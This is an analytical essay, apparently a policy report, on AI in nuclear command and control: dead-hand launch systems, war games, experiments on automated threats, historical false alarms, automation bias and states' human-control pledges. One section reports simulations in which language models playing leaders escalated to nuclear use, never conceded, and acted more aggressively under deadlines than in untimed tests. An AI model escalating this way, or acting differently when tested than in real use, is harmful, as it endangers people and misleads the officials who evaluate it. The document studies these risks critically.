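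Requiring agreement also makes the system more likely to miss a real attack. If each algorithm recognises 95% of real attacks and their errors are independent, all three will recognise about 86%. The other 14% would be left to a human, who may be dead or out of reach. This is Feaver's always/never dilemma again, because a safeguard against mistaken launch makes the system less likely to respond to a real attack.

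A more basic problem with the 2019 argument is that much of it concerns weapons that are hard to detect, and a faster computer cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has detected. Perimeter avoided this problem by waiting for explosions. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would respond to incoming weapons, which amounts to automated launch on warning. It would therefore lose the main advantage of a dead hand, which is that nobody has to act on a warning.

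The proposal drew quick criticism. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) pointed out its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system, and *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) said an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue". Shanahan later said he knew of no stronger supporter of military AI than himself, but called nuclear command "the one area I pause".

The best reply is probably Lowther and McGiffin's own first option. If enough weapons, communication links and people with authority can survive an attack, the president does not have to answer within six minutes. Mobile missiles alone would not be enough, because they are no use if every leader who could order a launch is dead. But the United States has already delegated launch authority in advance for that situation, and a government can also protect successors and backup command posts. These measures cost more than software, and delegation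 has its own dangers, but none of them requires a machine to decide that a war has begun.

### When players could lose control of their weapons

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game that gives some idea of how people react when they think an enemy can cut them off from their forces. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

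The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber "exploit", a weapon with a high chance of stopping the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They also randomly gave some teams a vulnerability, meaning that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A team could have both, one or neither. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

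Fear of losing control did not make vulnerable teams rush to fire. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second thought it had led to greater nuclear restraint. But many teams tried to get around the vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower commanders or even automating launch. Schneider and colleagues do not say how many teams chose automation.

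One team wrote that it would bring its command system "to an autonomous level". Another told lower commanders to retaliate for a nuclear attack or for a successful attack on the command system, and planned to inform the neighbour of this. A third would have announced that every nuclear site, including submarines, had standing authority to retaliate if the enemy used nuclear weapons or if "we lose the war". The last condition goes beyond nuclear retaliation because it also threatens an enemy that is winning with conventional weapons.

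The game's figures on nuclear attacks measure how often teams themselves chose to use nuclear weapons. No team did so in the first crisis. In the second, 21% of teams with only the exploit did, as did 11% of teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability. No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about the same size, these percentages represent only about six and three teams, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

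The exploit still matters for automation because players were willing to use it. In the second crisis, 82% of teams with only the exploit and 92% of teams with both used the exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command. A state that expects its rivals to do this has reason to worry about its ability to retaliate, which can give it a motive to automate.

The game probably exaggerates that motive. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit very powerful, and they consider such a weapon unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised command system with few backups. The players had about three hours for both crises, faced no live opponent, and did not have to explain how anyone would build an automated launch system during a crisis. Reader Supported News describes them as former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, but 56% of the full sample were senior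 professionals and 18% were students or in entry-level jobs. Sixteen percent had nuclear expertise.

The players' preferences are still informative. Several were ready to accept a machine they knew nothing about because the alternative was a weak command system. Real leaders in that position would have more expert advice, but also much more to lose.

### Would an autocrat trust a machine more than an officer?

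McGuire thinks the Soviet system came partly from doubts about whether people would obey a launch order. Horowitz extends this argument to autocrats in general, who often choose and promote officers for loyalty because they fear a coup, and who look for ways to depend on fewer soldiers. Machines could reduce the number of people between the ruler and the weapons. Horowitz therefore thinks autocrats might accept more dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear forces, even if their wish to centralise power makes them sceptical at first.

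This is plausible, but a ruler with an automated system still has to trust people. Engineers have to write and install the software, technicians have to maintain it, and someone has to guard the switch. A disloyal engineer might disable the whole force at once, while one disloyal missile crew would affect only a few weapons. Officers can also watch one another, but few people in a dictatorship would understand the software well enough to catch a saboteur.

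How much a ruler gains from automated launch depends largely on what the ruler fears most. A ruler who worries that officers will refuse a launch order gains something from a machine that carries it out. The gain is smaller if the ruler worries that officers will seize the weapons, since they could seize the machine instead. A ruler who fears a coup should be especially wary of a system that treats silence from the leadership as proof of an attack. War on the Rocks describes Perimeter as such a system, with no separate check for explosions. If that description were accurate, plotters who cut the ruler's telephone lines during a crisis could have started a nuclear war.

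A ruler who distrusts his officers is therefore most likely to automate launch when he also doubts that his forces would survive a first strike, because he may believe that he has only minutes to act and that nobody will obey. An autocrat who is confident that his forces would survive has time to replace unreliable officers or watch them.

Horowitz thinks even a military that fears decapitation is less likely to automate than the theory suggests, because awareness of software's weaknesses is growing. His evidence is mostly about the United States, so it is less reassuring about a ruler whose generals are afraid to report problems.

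### Threats that leave something to chance

A leader may also want automation for coercion, to make nuclear threats more believable. If two states can each survive a first strike and retaliate, neither can sensibly carry out a threat to use nuclear weapons over a limited dispute. Both know this, so the threat is hard to believe.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state could still threaten to raise the risk of a war that neither side wanted. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and the tactic is known as brinkmanship. In his example, two mountain climbers are tied together, and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump would be absurd, since both would die. But the climber can move towards the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in before that happens.

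The threat can work even if war is not certain to follow. If the target values what is at stake at 5 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war, it should give in once resisting adds more than 5 percentage points to the chance of war. The state making the threat runs the same risk, so it needs to care more about the dispute or be better at enduring fear.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automated launch could serve the same purpose, because a computer will not hold back from a suicidal launch unless someone has programmed it to. This works only if the other side knows about the automation and can still back down. If both states automated their threats, they could end up in a war that neither leader could stop.

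### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

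In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures the threat's credibility. They also said whether they supported crossing the line, which measures the threat's effectiveness.

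The researchers ran three studies. The first two recruited members of the public and showed each person one version. The first study told people outright that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision, but the researchers dropped this wording from the later studies because it might have exaggerated the effect. The third study surveyed Members of Parliament (MPs), who saw both versions in random order because there were so few of them.

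| Study | Participants | Did automation make the threat more credible? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2023) | 800 members of the public | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% |
| 2 (February 2024) | About 1,060 members of the public | Yes | Not clearly: the effect pointed the same way but was not statistically significant |
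| 3 (October 2024) | 117 MPs | No: about 39% in both versions | Yes: support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower |

In theory, automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable, but the MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so more careful to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make retreat easier to explain to voters. Both are reasonable guesses, but the study tested neither. The 9-point shift also represents only about ten of the 117 MPs.

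In the first study, automation increased the perceived chance of an accidental nuclear attack by more than 13 points even if NATO did not cross the line, so backing down would have seemed more dangerous too. The average gap between the danger of resisting and the danger of giving in hardly changed, although by Schelling's logic that gap should persuade a target to give in. Perhaps participants assumed that the machine would be switched off once the crisis ended. They may also have reacted to the general horror of the situation without comparing the two risks. The MPs did not think automation made accidents more likely.

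Schwartz and Horowitz expected automated nuclear threats to provoke a stronger reaction against Russia than ordinary nuclear threats. In the first study, however, automated threats did not increase support for military spending or reduce support for nuclear disarmament relative to ordinary ones. In an earlier version of the paper, they do report a stronger reaction among the public to automated threats than to vague threats that do not mention nuclear weapons. A leader who moves from vague threats to an automated one might therefore provoke a reaction that the comparison with ordinary nuclear threats does not show.

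All of this evidence concerns people who receive a threat, so it can't show that Putin, or any other leader, would want to make one. To show that, researchers would need to know how such leaders weigh a gain in bargaining power against the risk of losing control, which they can't learn from British MPs.

A rough calculation suggests why a leader might decline automation. If it raised the chance of the rival backing down by 9 points, and the leader valued the prize at 10, the gain would be worth 0.9. If he valued a nuclear war at minus 1,000, he should reject automation if it added more than about 1 in 1,100 to the risk of one. The added risk could be much larger, because 42% to 47% of participants in the first study still supported crossing the line, and a real automated system would fire if NATO crossed it. The gain could also be smaller, because a 9-point change in MPs' opinions need not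 mean a 9-point change in what a government does. But a leader who is losing a war, and expects to lose power or his life as a result, might value the prize far more highly and choose automation.

The bargain looks better if the leader only pretends to automate.

### Does coercion make inspection unnecessary?

Automation meant for coercion may seem to need little verification, because a leader has to announce the system to frighten a rival with it. Inspectors would have to look for a system meant for retaliation, since it could be kept secret.

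If a treaty banned automated launch, a leader who announced such a system would be admitting a violation, and other states could respond without inspecting anything. The treaty could also ban threats to use automated launch, so that even a bluff would be a violation.

But announcing an automated launch system does not prove that it exists. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that if automated threats work, states have an incentive to bluff and get the benefit without the risk. Even a leader who was telling the truth would find it hard to prove, since he would be unlikely to share the source code. The experiments avoided this problem by having intelligence agencies confirm the threat.

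Announcing automated launch can raise a rival's estimate of the chance of a launch even if the rival doubts the announcement. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader would fire if the decision were still his, and a 30% chance that he has handed it to a machine that is certain to fire. The overall chance of a launch is then 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 10%, or 37%. The rival has a strong reason to find out whether the machine is in control, because challenging the leader may be sensible if he is bluffing but would be disastrous if he is not. Verification therefore becomes more valuable after an announcement, even though it is no longer needed to prove a breach.

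Monitoring also becomes a weaker deterrent. The compliance condition assumes that a violator is worse off if caught, but a leader who automates for coercion wants his rival to find out. Better monitoring would make his threat more convincing. Other states would have to deter him by penalizing the threat, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that these states declare in advance that they would impose economic sanctions on any state they caught building such a system.

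A state can keep a retaliation system secret, but a secret system does not deter anyone. Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president tell the adversary when the American system is on, and some of Schneider's teams planned to do the same. A state that wants deterrence has reason to reveal that the system exists but hide its sensors, location and exact triggers, because an enemy could use those details to fool the system.

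Secrecy makes more sense if the system is meant to reassure the state's own leaders. They may want to know that their deaths would be avenged, or want the confidence to wait before firing. The system can reassure them without being announced, so a rival may learn of it only through spies or inspectors. A secret system is also the kind most likely to react to something the rival did not know was dangerous.

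A state could also convert one kind of machine into the other. It could secretly build a system that fires only after nuclear explosions on its territory, then change the trigger during a crisis and announce that the system will now fire if foreign aircraft attack its troops. Other states would learn of the violation when they had the least time to respond. Nitze's standard is that verification should catch cheating early enough to deny the cheater any benefit, and an announcement like that would come too late to meet it.

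## Risks that remain when a human makes the launch decision

A state that never builds an automated launch system could still face most of the dangers that AI brings to nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin divides these dangers by source. A rival might use AI to find and destroy the state's nuclear forces, and the state's own AI might mislead its leaders, for example by making them too sure that an attack is under way.

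Leaders have a selfish reason to worry about their own systems, since a faulty warning could drag them into a nuclear war. When it comes to threatening a rival's forces, self-interest can point the other way. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to develop AI that tracks the other's submarines, and that they value the outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | B holds back | B tracks submarines |
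|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A tracks submarines | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B each get one point more by tracking, whatever the other does. Both therefore track and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if neither did. This can happen even if both leaders are cautious and would never let a machine decide on a launch.

Self-interest gives a state reason to be cautious about its own AI warning software, but less cautious than other countries would want, because the state's own interest doesn't include the harm a mistaken war would do to them. Suppose a cheap, unreliable warning system is worth 1 to the state that installs it, while the added risk of a mistaken war does 3 in harm to that state and another 3 to its rival. The state won't install the system, whatever its rival does. But if fear of a surprise attack raised the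 system's value to 4, the state would install it, even though the total harm to both countries would be 6.

### Finding a submarine and keeping track of it

In Lin's example, a rival that could locate submarines by combining AI with advanced sensors might be more tempted to try a disarming first strike.

One sighting is not enough to destroy a submarine. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position after three hours, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. The attacker therefore has to follow it continuously or find it again shortly before striking. AI would presumably help most here, by picking faint signals out of the noise from many sensors faster than analysts can.

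The attacker also has to find nearly every submarine at once. If four are at sea and the attacker has an 80% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. To have a 90% chance of finding all four, it would need a chance of more than 97% for each. These figures hold only if finding one submarine makes it no easier to find the others. A breakthrough in sensors might reveal all of them together, and the chance of finding all four could then be close to 80%.

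Small submarine fleets are more vulnerable to tracking. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and it usually has only one on patrol, so a rival would need to track just that submarine to threaten the weapons Britain counts on to survive an attack.

Lin presents AI-aided tracking of submarines as a possibility, but his source, a 2019 primer on underwater drones, is not evidence that any navy can do it. The lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a navy that had succeeded would keep that secret. If a rival's progress in AI makes leaders doubt that their submarines are safe and pushes them towards launch on warning, it also makes the flaws in their own warning system more dangerous.

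### How a leader with full authority could be misled

Suppose satellite data indicate several missile launches, radars have detected nothing yet, and intelligence officers can find no sign that the rival is preparing for war. Under the US procedure, staff compare these sources. Sensor-fusion software would merge them into a single estimate, such as an 85% chance that an attack is under way. That saves time, but a leader who sees only the final figure can't tell that the sources disagree.

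Another program might then use the judgement to list several ways to retaliate, estimate how many enemy missiles each would destroy and recommend one. It would make these estimates on the assumption that the attack is real. If the list leaves out the 85% figure, the leader sees a precise plan but not how uncertain the warning behind it is.

A leader deciding whether to launch may have less than ten minutes and cannot repeat the machine's analysis. An explanation of the machine's output may not help much either. Lin points out that machine learning is statistical. It can show that certain signals usually accompany a missile launch, but without other techniques it cannot establish what caused them this time. If a computer fault had produced the signals, it could still be true that the data closely resembled earlier launches, but that explanation would be useless to the leader.

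The leader could still refuse to fire, but they would need a reason to doubt the warning to justify refusing. The software might have removed the best reason when it merged the sources.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a computer in live use. Lin argues that an AI system that integrated all the warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Recognising the mistake took someone who could look beyond that data.

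His argument is right if the AI gets its data from the computer with the tape in it, because a second check adds little when it relies on the same faulty source, whether a person or a machine does the checking. In 1979, officers checked the display against the satellites and radars themselves, which had detected no missiles. An AI system with its own connections to those sensors would have had the same contradictory evidence and might have caught the error within seconds.

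The Soviet false alarm would have been harder for a machine to recognize. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. US-Soviet relations were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He did not fully trust the new system, and he thought the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered as the glow of rocket engines.

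An AI system with only the satellite data would probably have reported an attack, unless its training had included similar reflections of sunlight. Radar could not have immediately confirmed or ruled out an attack, because missiles from the United States would take minutes to rise above the radars' horizon. Petrov's best argument was about what an enemy would plausibly do, which sensors cannot measure.

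Some invented numbers show how much this argument is worth. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack on any given day, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

A system that detects 99% of attacks can still be wrong in ten alarms out of eleven, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real would then be about 9%. If only 1% of real attacks would begin with five or fewer missiles, while 90% of false alarms look that small, the chance that an alarm showing so few missiles is real falls to about 0.1%.

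In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 per day. The same alarm would then mean a 91% chance that the attack was real, or 10% if they also considered the number of missiles. Engineers could build this reasoning into software, but someone would have to estimate how likely the enemy is to attack and in what way.

Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what the warning meant. He had no power to launch anything, so a rule that required a human only for the final decision would have let a machine replace him. The US policy is broader, at least on paper. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Trump administration said in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions.

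Two false alarms that people caught do not prove that people generally judge warnings better than machines do. An officer who trusted his instincts as Petrov did might also dismiss a warning of a real attack. For a state that can retaliate after absorbing an attack, though, believing a false warning may be far worse than dismissing a real one.

### How far people defer to machines

Whether a leader would behave like Petrov depends partly on automation bias. Lin says this bias is common, but he cites only a consulting firm's web page and a Forbes article, which are weak support for a claim about heads of government in a nuclear crisis.

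Air defence provides better evidence. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, but soldiers made the decision to fire. They had the authority to hold fire and about a minute to decide. British investigators found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

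A president differs from a Patriot crew in ways that could matter. Presidents have advisers, are used to rejecting advice, and know that the consequences would be vastly greater. But the crew had trained on the system, while a president may have practised very little for a nuclear attack. Petrov had helped write the instructions for his system and knew its weaknesses, but a political leader almost certainly wouldn't know the weaknesses of theirs.

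Neither Schneider's war game nor Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments measured whether leaders follow a machine's mistaken advice, so the size of automation bias in nuclear decisions is still largely a guess. Researchers could test for it directly by putting experienced officials through the same timed crisis simulation, giving some a false warning from an AI system and others the same warning from a human analyst, and comparing how often each group rejected it.

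### What the King's College simulations counted

Singer's figure of 95% comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a preprint by Payne, a professor at King's College London. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

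On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out attack on cities. Payne assigned each action a hidden number: 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

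The number 95% appears twice in the results, for different things:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one side made nuclear signals | All 21 games |
| Both sides made nuclear signals | 95% of games |
| At least one side reached level 450 or higher, which Payne calls "tactical use" | 95% of games |
| At least one side reached level 850 or higher, which Payne calls "strategic threats" | 76% of games |
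| A side reached all-out nuclear war | Three times |

King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), has signalling in its headline and quotes Payne on tactical use further down. Singer describes the models as resorting to nuclear weapons, which matches the second 95% figure. That figure can include threats as well as strikes, because two of the actions above level 450, at 850 and 950, are threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three different games and nobody later used a weapon in any of them, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, which would still be high.

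In the simulation, an action at level 125 or above also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model had chosen. Such accidents happened in 86% of games. Two of the three all-out wars began this way after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

The rules encouraged escalation. In general, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that survival required decisive nuclear action. No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Players had little reason to concede under these rules, though Payne finds the result alarming and suggests that training may make concessions hard for models to choose. No humans played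 under the same rules, so it is difficult to tell how much of the behaviour came from the models rather than the game.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

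In Payne's games, language models played the leaders instead of advising them. A model playing a president with a reputation to defend may act differently from one that a real president asks for options, and a real president can ignore the model or ask someone else. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The games are therefore weak evidence of whether a leader would start a nuclear war on a model's advice.

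The games do give a reason to distrust tests of an AI adviser. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached level 450 only 17% of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of them. Each deadline came with its own scenario, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. But officials who tested such a model only in exercises without a deadline might think it cautious, and a missile warning comes with a very short deadline.

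In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay says he thinks the King's games offer limited insight into real escalation. He supplies an AI model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then runs hundreds of simulations of more specific conflicts, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, a side tends to use nuclear weapons first when it is about to lose a regional war, and the strikes usually remain limited. He wants AI to help analysts explore many possible paths through a crisis, while humans make the decisions.

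Keay reports that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions. But he also gave the model insights from war games, so it may partly be repeating what people had already concluded, which weakens the confirmation. His proposal is safer than giving a leader advice during an alert, because analysts can spend months finding the mistakes. Some could still reach a leader later, through war plans that planners wrote with the model's help.

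### What armed forces want from AI

US officials agree with Singer about the launch order but want to use AI for much of the work before and after it. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officers discuss using AI to speed up decisions, deliver orders quickly and securely, process intelligence and manage maintenance. They insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons.

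The same officers say that humans must be "in or at least on the loop". A person on the loop, unlike one in it, usually supervises a machine that carries on unless stopped. A supervisor who has only a few minutes and tends to trust the machine may provide very little protection.

Shanahan saw no sign in 2025 that AI had been directly integrated into nuclear command systems, but thinks it is likely to enter them over the next decade and to play a larger role in supporting decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that the United States will first add AI to early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

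General Cotton's plan to use AI to speed up decision-making at US Strategic Command could mean faster staff work or an earlier decision. If staff process the data three minutes faster, the president has three more minutes to think, unless everyone simply reaches a decision three minutes earlier. Shanahan thinks that greatly accelerating nuclear decisions, or reducing human involvement in launch decisions, would probably do more harm than good. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes both men, who may agree if Cotton meant faster staff work.

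These statements describe plans, which may run late or fail, and commanders who want money for new technology have reason to sound enthusiastic about it. But the statements make it hard to argue that armed forces have no interest in using AI for nuclear decisions, unless "decision" means only the final order.

### Conventional attacks and less time to decide

AI can put pressure on a leader even if it has no role in nuclear command. Lin imagines a future war in which a state authorises an AI system to make non-nuclear attacks on enemy satellites that track and target conventional forces. If those satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may think a nuclear attack is coming.

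The state using the AI has some reason to avoid this, because it would suffer from nuclear escalation too, but it has to recognise the danger first. The people who choose the targets may know how much a satellite helps the enemy's army without knowing how much the enemy's nuclear command depends on it, and the enemy will want to keep that secret. Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars showed that the danger is not confined to satellites.

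Speed makes misunderstandings harder to correct. The US strikes on Iran in 2026 averaged about 15 targets an hour. At that rate, no political leader could consider how each strike might look to a nuclear-armed enemy. If conventional strikes disabled several of that enemy's radars in an afternoon, its leader would have to decide within hours whether the strikes were part of the conventional war or preparation for a nuclear one.

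Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads US Strategic Command, raised a similar worry at an intelligence conference in August 2026. According to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, he said AI may let adversaries improve cyber attacks or speed up targeting in ways that leave less time to decide and increase the risk of escalation. He also warned of deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns aimed at leaders' decisions. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British government on non-nuclear command systems and attacks on them, similarly notes that AI-generated content makes it harder to tell reliable information from noise.

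People may need information from outside the sensors to recognise a false alarm, and fake content can make that information misleading. Petrov could draw on a general sense of how a nuclear war would begin. A leader who sees a convincing fake video of an enemy general announcing an attack, just as a satellite wrongly reports one, would be less likely to recognise the error.

### Limits a state can set for itself

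Lin recommends self-restraint, which depends on choosing carefully where to use AI. He gives six conditions that make a use less risky. The table shows how they apply to predictive maintenance and to software that merges early-warning data.

| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Early-warning fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually: technicians replace a good part or repair a broken one late | No: a false alarm could lead to nuclear war |
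| Commercial users do something similar | Yes: airlines and factories predict failures too | Partly: companies merge sensor data, but not to detect a missile attack |
| People have time to review the output | Yes: days or weeks | Hardly: a few minutes |
| Engineers can test the output against a clear right answer | Yes: the part fails or it doesn't | Partly: they can use missile tests and space launches, but not real nuclear attacks |
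| People can manage without the AI | Yes: they return to a fixed schedule | Only if staff still practise comparing the separate sensors |
| Something independent can limit the damage | Yes: inspections and spare parts | Before a launch, people can check the sensors directly; afterwards, nobody can recall a missile |

Predictive maintenance meets all six conditions fairly well. Early-warning fusion clearly fails two and meets the others only in part or with extra effort. Lin says the conditions have no common scale and that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. But a simple count could mislead, because a commercial version of the software does not make up for the possibility of nuclear war. The stakes should probably carry more weight than any other condition.

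Even maintenance software could do serious harm in unusual circumstances. If it wrongly approved the same faulty part in every missile, the whole force might fail together, and an enemy who could tamper with the software might try to cause such a failure. Human inspection of a random sample of missiles would reduce the danger at little cost.

States also have trouble learning from experience when mistakes are rare. A warning system that raises a false alarm once every ten years on average has about a 61% chance of running for five years without one. Officials could take five quiet years as proof that the system is reliable and remove the staff who check it. The system would then fail another of Lin's conditions, because nobody could manage without it.

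Self-restraint therefore works best where errors are frequent and visible enough for engineers to correct them before they do much harm. Maintenance meets these conditions much better than early warning does. Self-restraint also does nothing to stop a rival from tracking a country's submarines.

### How AI could reduce the danger

A state that refused all AI in early warning would also take a risk, because current systems make mistakes. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing US warning systems are semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The Federation of American Scientists adds that better detection could strengthen deterrence if the government manages hazards such as automation bias, invented outputs, software flaws and threats to second-strike forces.

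AI might have prevented both historical false alarms. Software trained on many images of sunlit clouds could have recognised the reflection that triggered the Soviet satellite warning, and a program that constantly compared NORAD's displays with the original sensor data could have exposed the training tape. In each case, the AI would have been checking for signs that a warning was false. A state could build a system that does only this and cannot raise an alarm itself. An enemy might try to trick it into dismissing a real attack, but a state with a secure second-strike force could still retaliate after that mistake.

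AI could reduce false alarms and still raise the risk of a mistaken launch, if it makes leaders more likely to fire when an alarm comes. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days, and the leader, who knows how unreliable it is, has a 1% chance of firing in response. AI then reduces false alarms to one every 10,000 days, but the leader trusts the new system enough that the chance of firing rises to 15%. The daily risk of a mistaken launch rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1.5 in 100,000. Some of the extra trust is justified, since under the earlier assumptions an alarm from the better system has about a 50% chance of being real, compared with 9% before. The improvement makes the country safer only if leaders still wait for other evidence before firing.

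AI could also help a state control who gets near its weapons. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of trouble such as debt, crime, drug misuse or mental illness. Lin suggests AI could sort through this information and pass worrying cases to human reviewers. It could also help confirm identities at a site's entrance, for instance by recognising how people walk.

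Human review would be essential because dangerous people, like attacks, are rare, so most of the people the software flags could be harmless. If 10 of 10,000 workers were a real danger, and the software flagged 9 of them and 2% of everyone else, it would flag about 209 people, about 200 of them harmless. That could still help reviewers, who would have about 209 cases to examine closely instead of 10,000.

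Better software for screening officers might even make automated launch less attractive to a ruler who distrusts them, because he would worry less that they would disobey him. But he could also use the software to remove officers who think independently, and they may be the most likely to question a false alarm.

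## Pledges, national laws and hotlines that need no inspection

Self-restraint reassures other countries only if they hear about it. In joint statements, policy documents and one US law, several nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. These promises give nobody a right to inspect. Their value depends on what their wording commits a state to and what the state would lose by breaking them.

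### What the nine states have promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a broad joint promise in a 2022 working paper for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* quotes it alongside similar words from the October 2022 US nuclear posture review. The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is narrower. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* gives the White House wording and reports that an official Chinese summary echoed it.

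Russia, China and the three Western powers issued a joint statement in January 2022, which the Venezuelan newspaper Últimas Noticias printed in full. For India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, the discussion below covers only their votes on a December 2025 UN resolution. A vote reveals less than a statement, and any of the four may have said more elsewhere.

| State | What it said, or how it voted | Date | Legal force | What remains undefined |
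|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom and United States | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | 2022 | Political pledge | Which actions are "critical", and how much the human must know |
| United States | A human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | October 2022 | Government policy, which a later president can change | What the human must be able to change |
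| United States | Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025: AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out the president's decision | December 2024 | US law, in the form of a policy statement | How much AI may shape warnings and advice |
| United States and China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 16 November 2024 | Political pledge | What counts as control, and everything before the decision |
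| Russia | Will maintain and strengthen national measures against unauthorised or unintended nuclear use | January 2022 | Political pledge | Any role for AI or for human control, since the text mentions neither |
| Russia | Voted against UN Resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | None | Its reasons, and its own rule on AI |
| India | Abstained on Resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | None | The same |
| Pakistan | Abstained on Resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | None | The same |
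| Israel | Voted against Resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | None | The same |
| North Korea | Voted against Resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | None | The same |

The US-Chinese statement covers only "the decision", whereas the 2022 working paper covers actions critical to "informing and executing" it. If a president approved a strike recommended by Lin's fully automated chain, that would satisfy the US-Chinese statement, because a human made the decision. It would probably breach the working paper, because no human helped judge whether an attack was under way, and that judgement is surely critical to informing a decision to retaliate. China has therefore promised less than the three Western powers, although newspapers tend to report all the promises as "human control".

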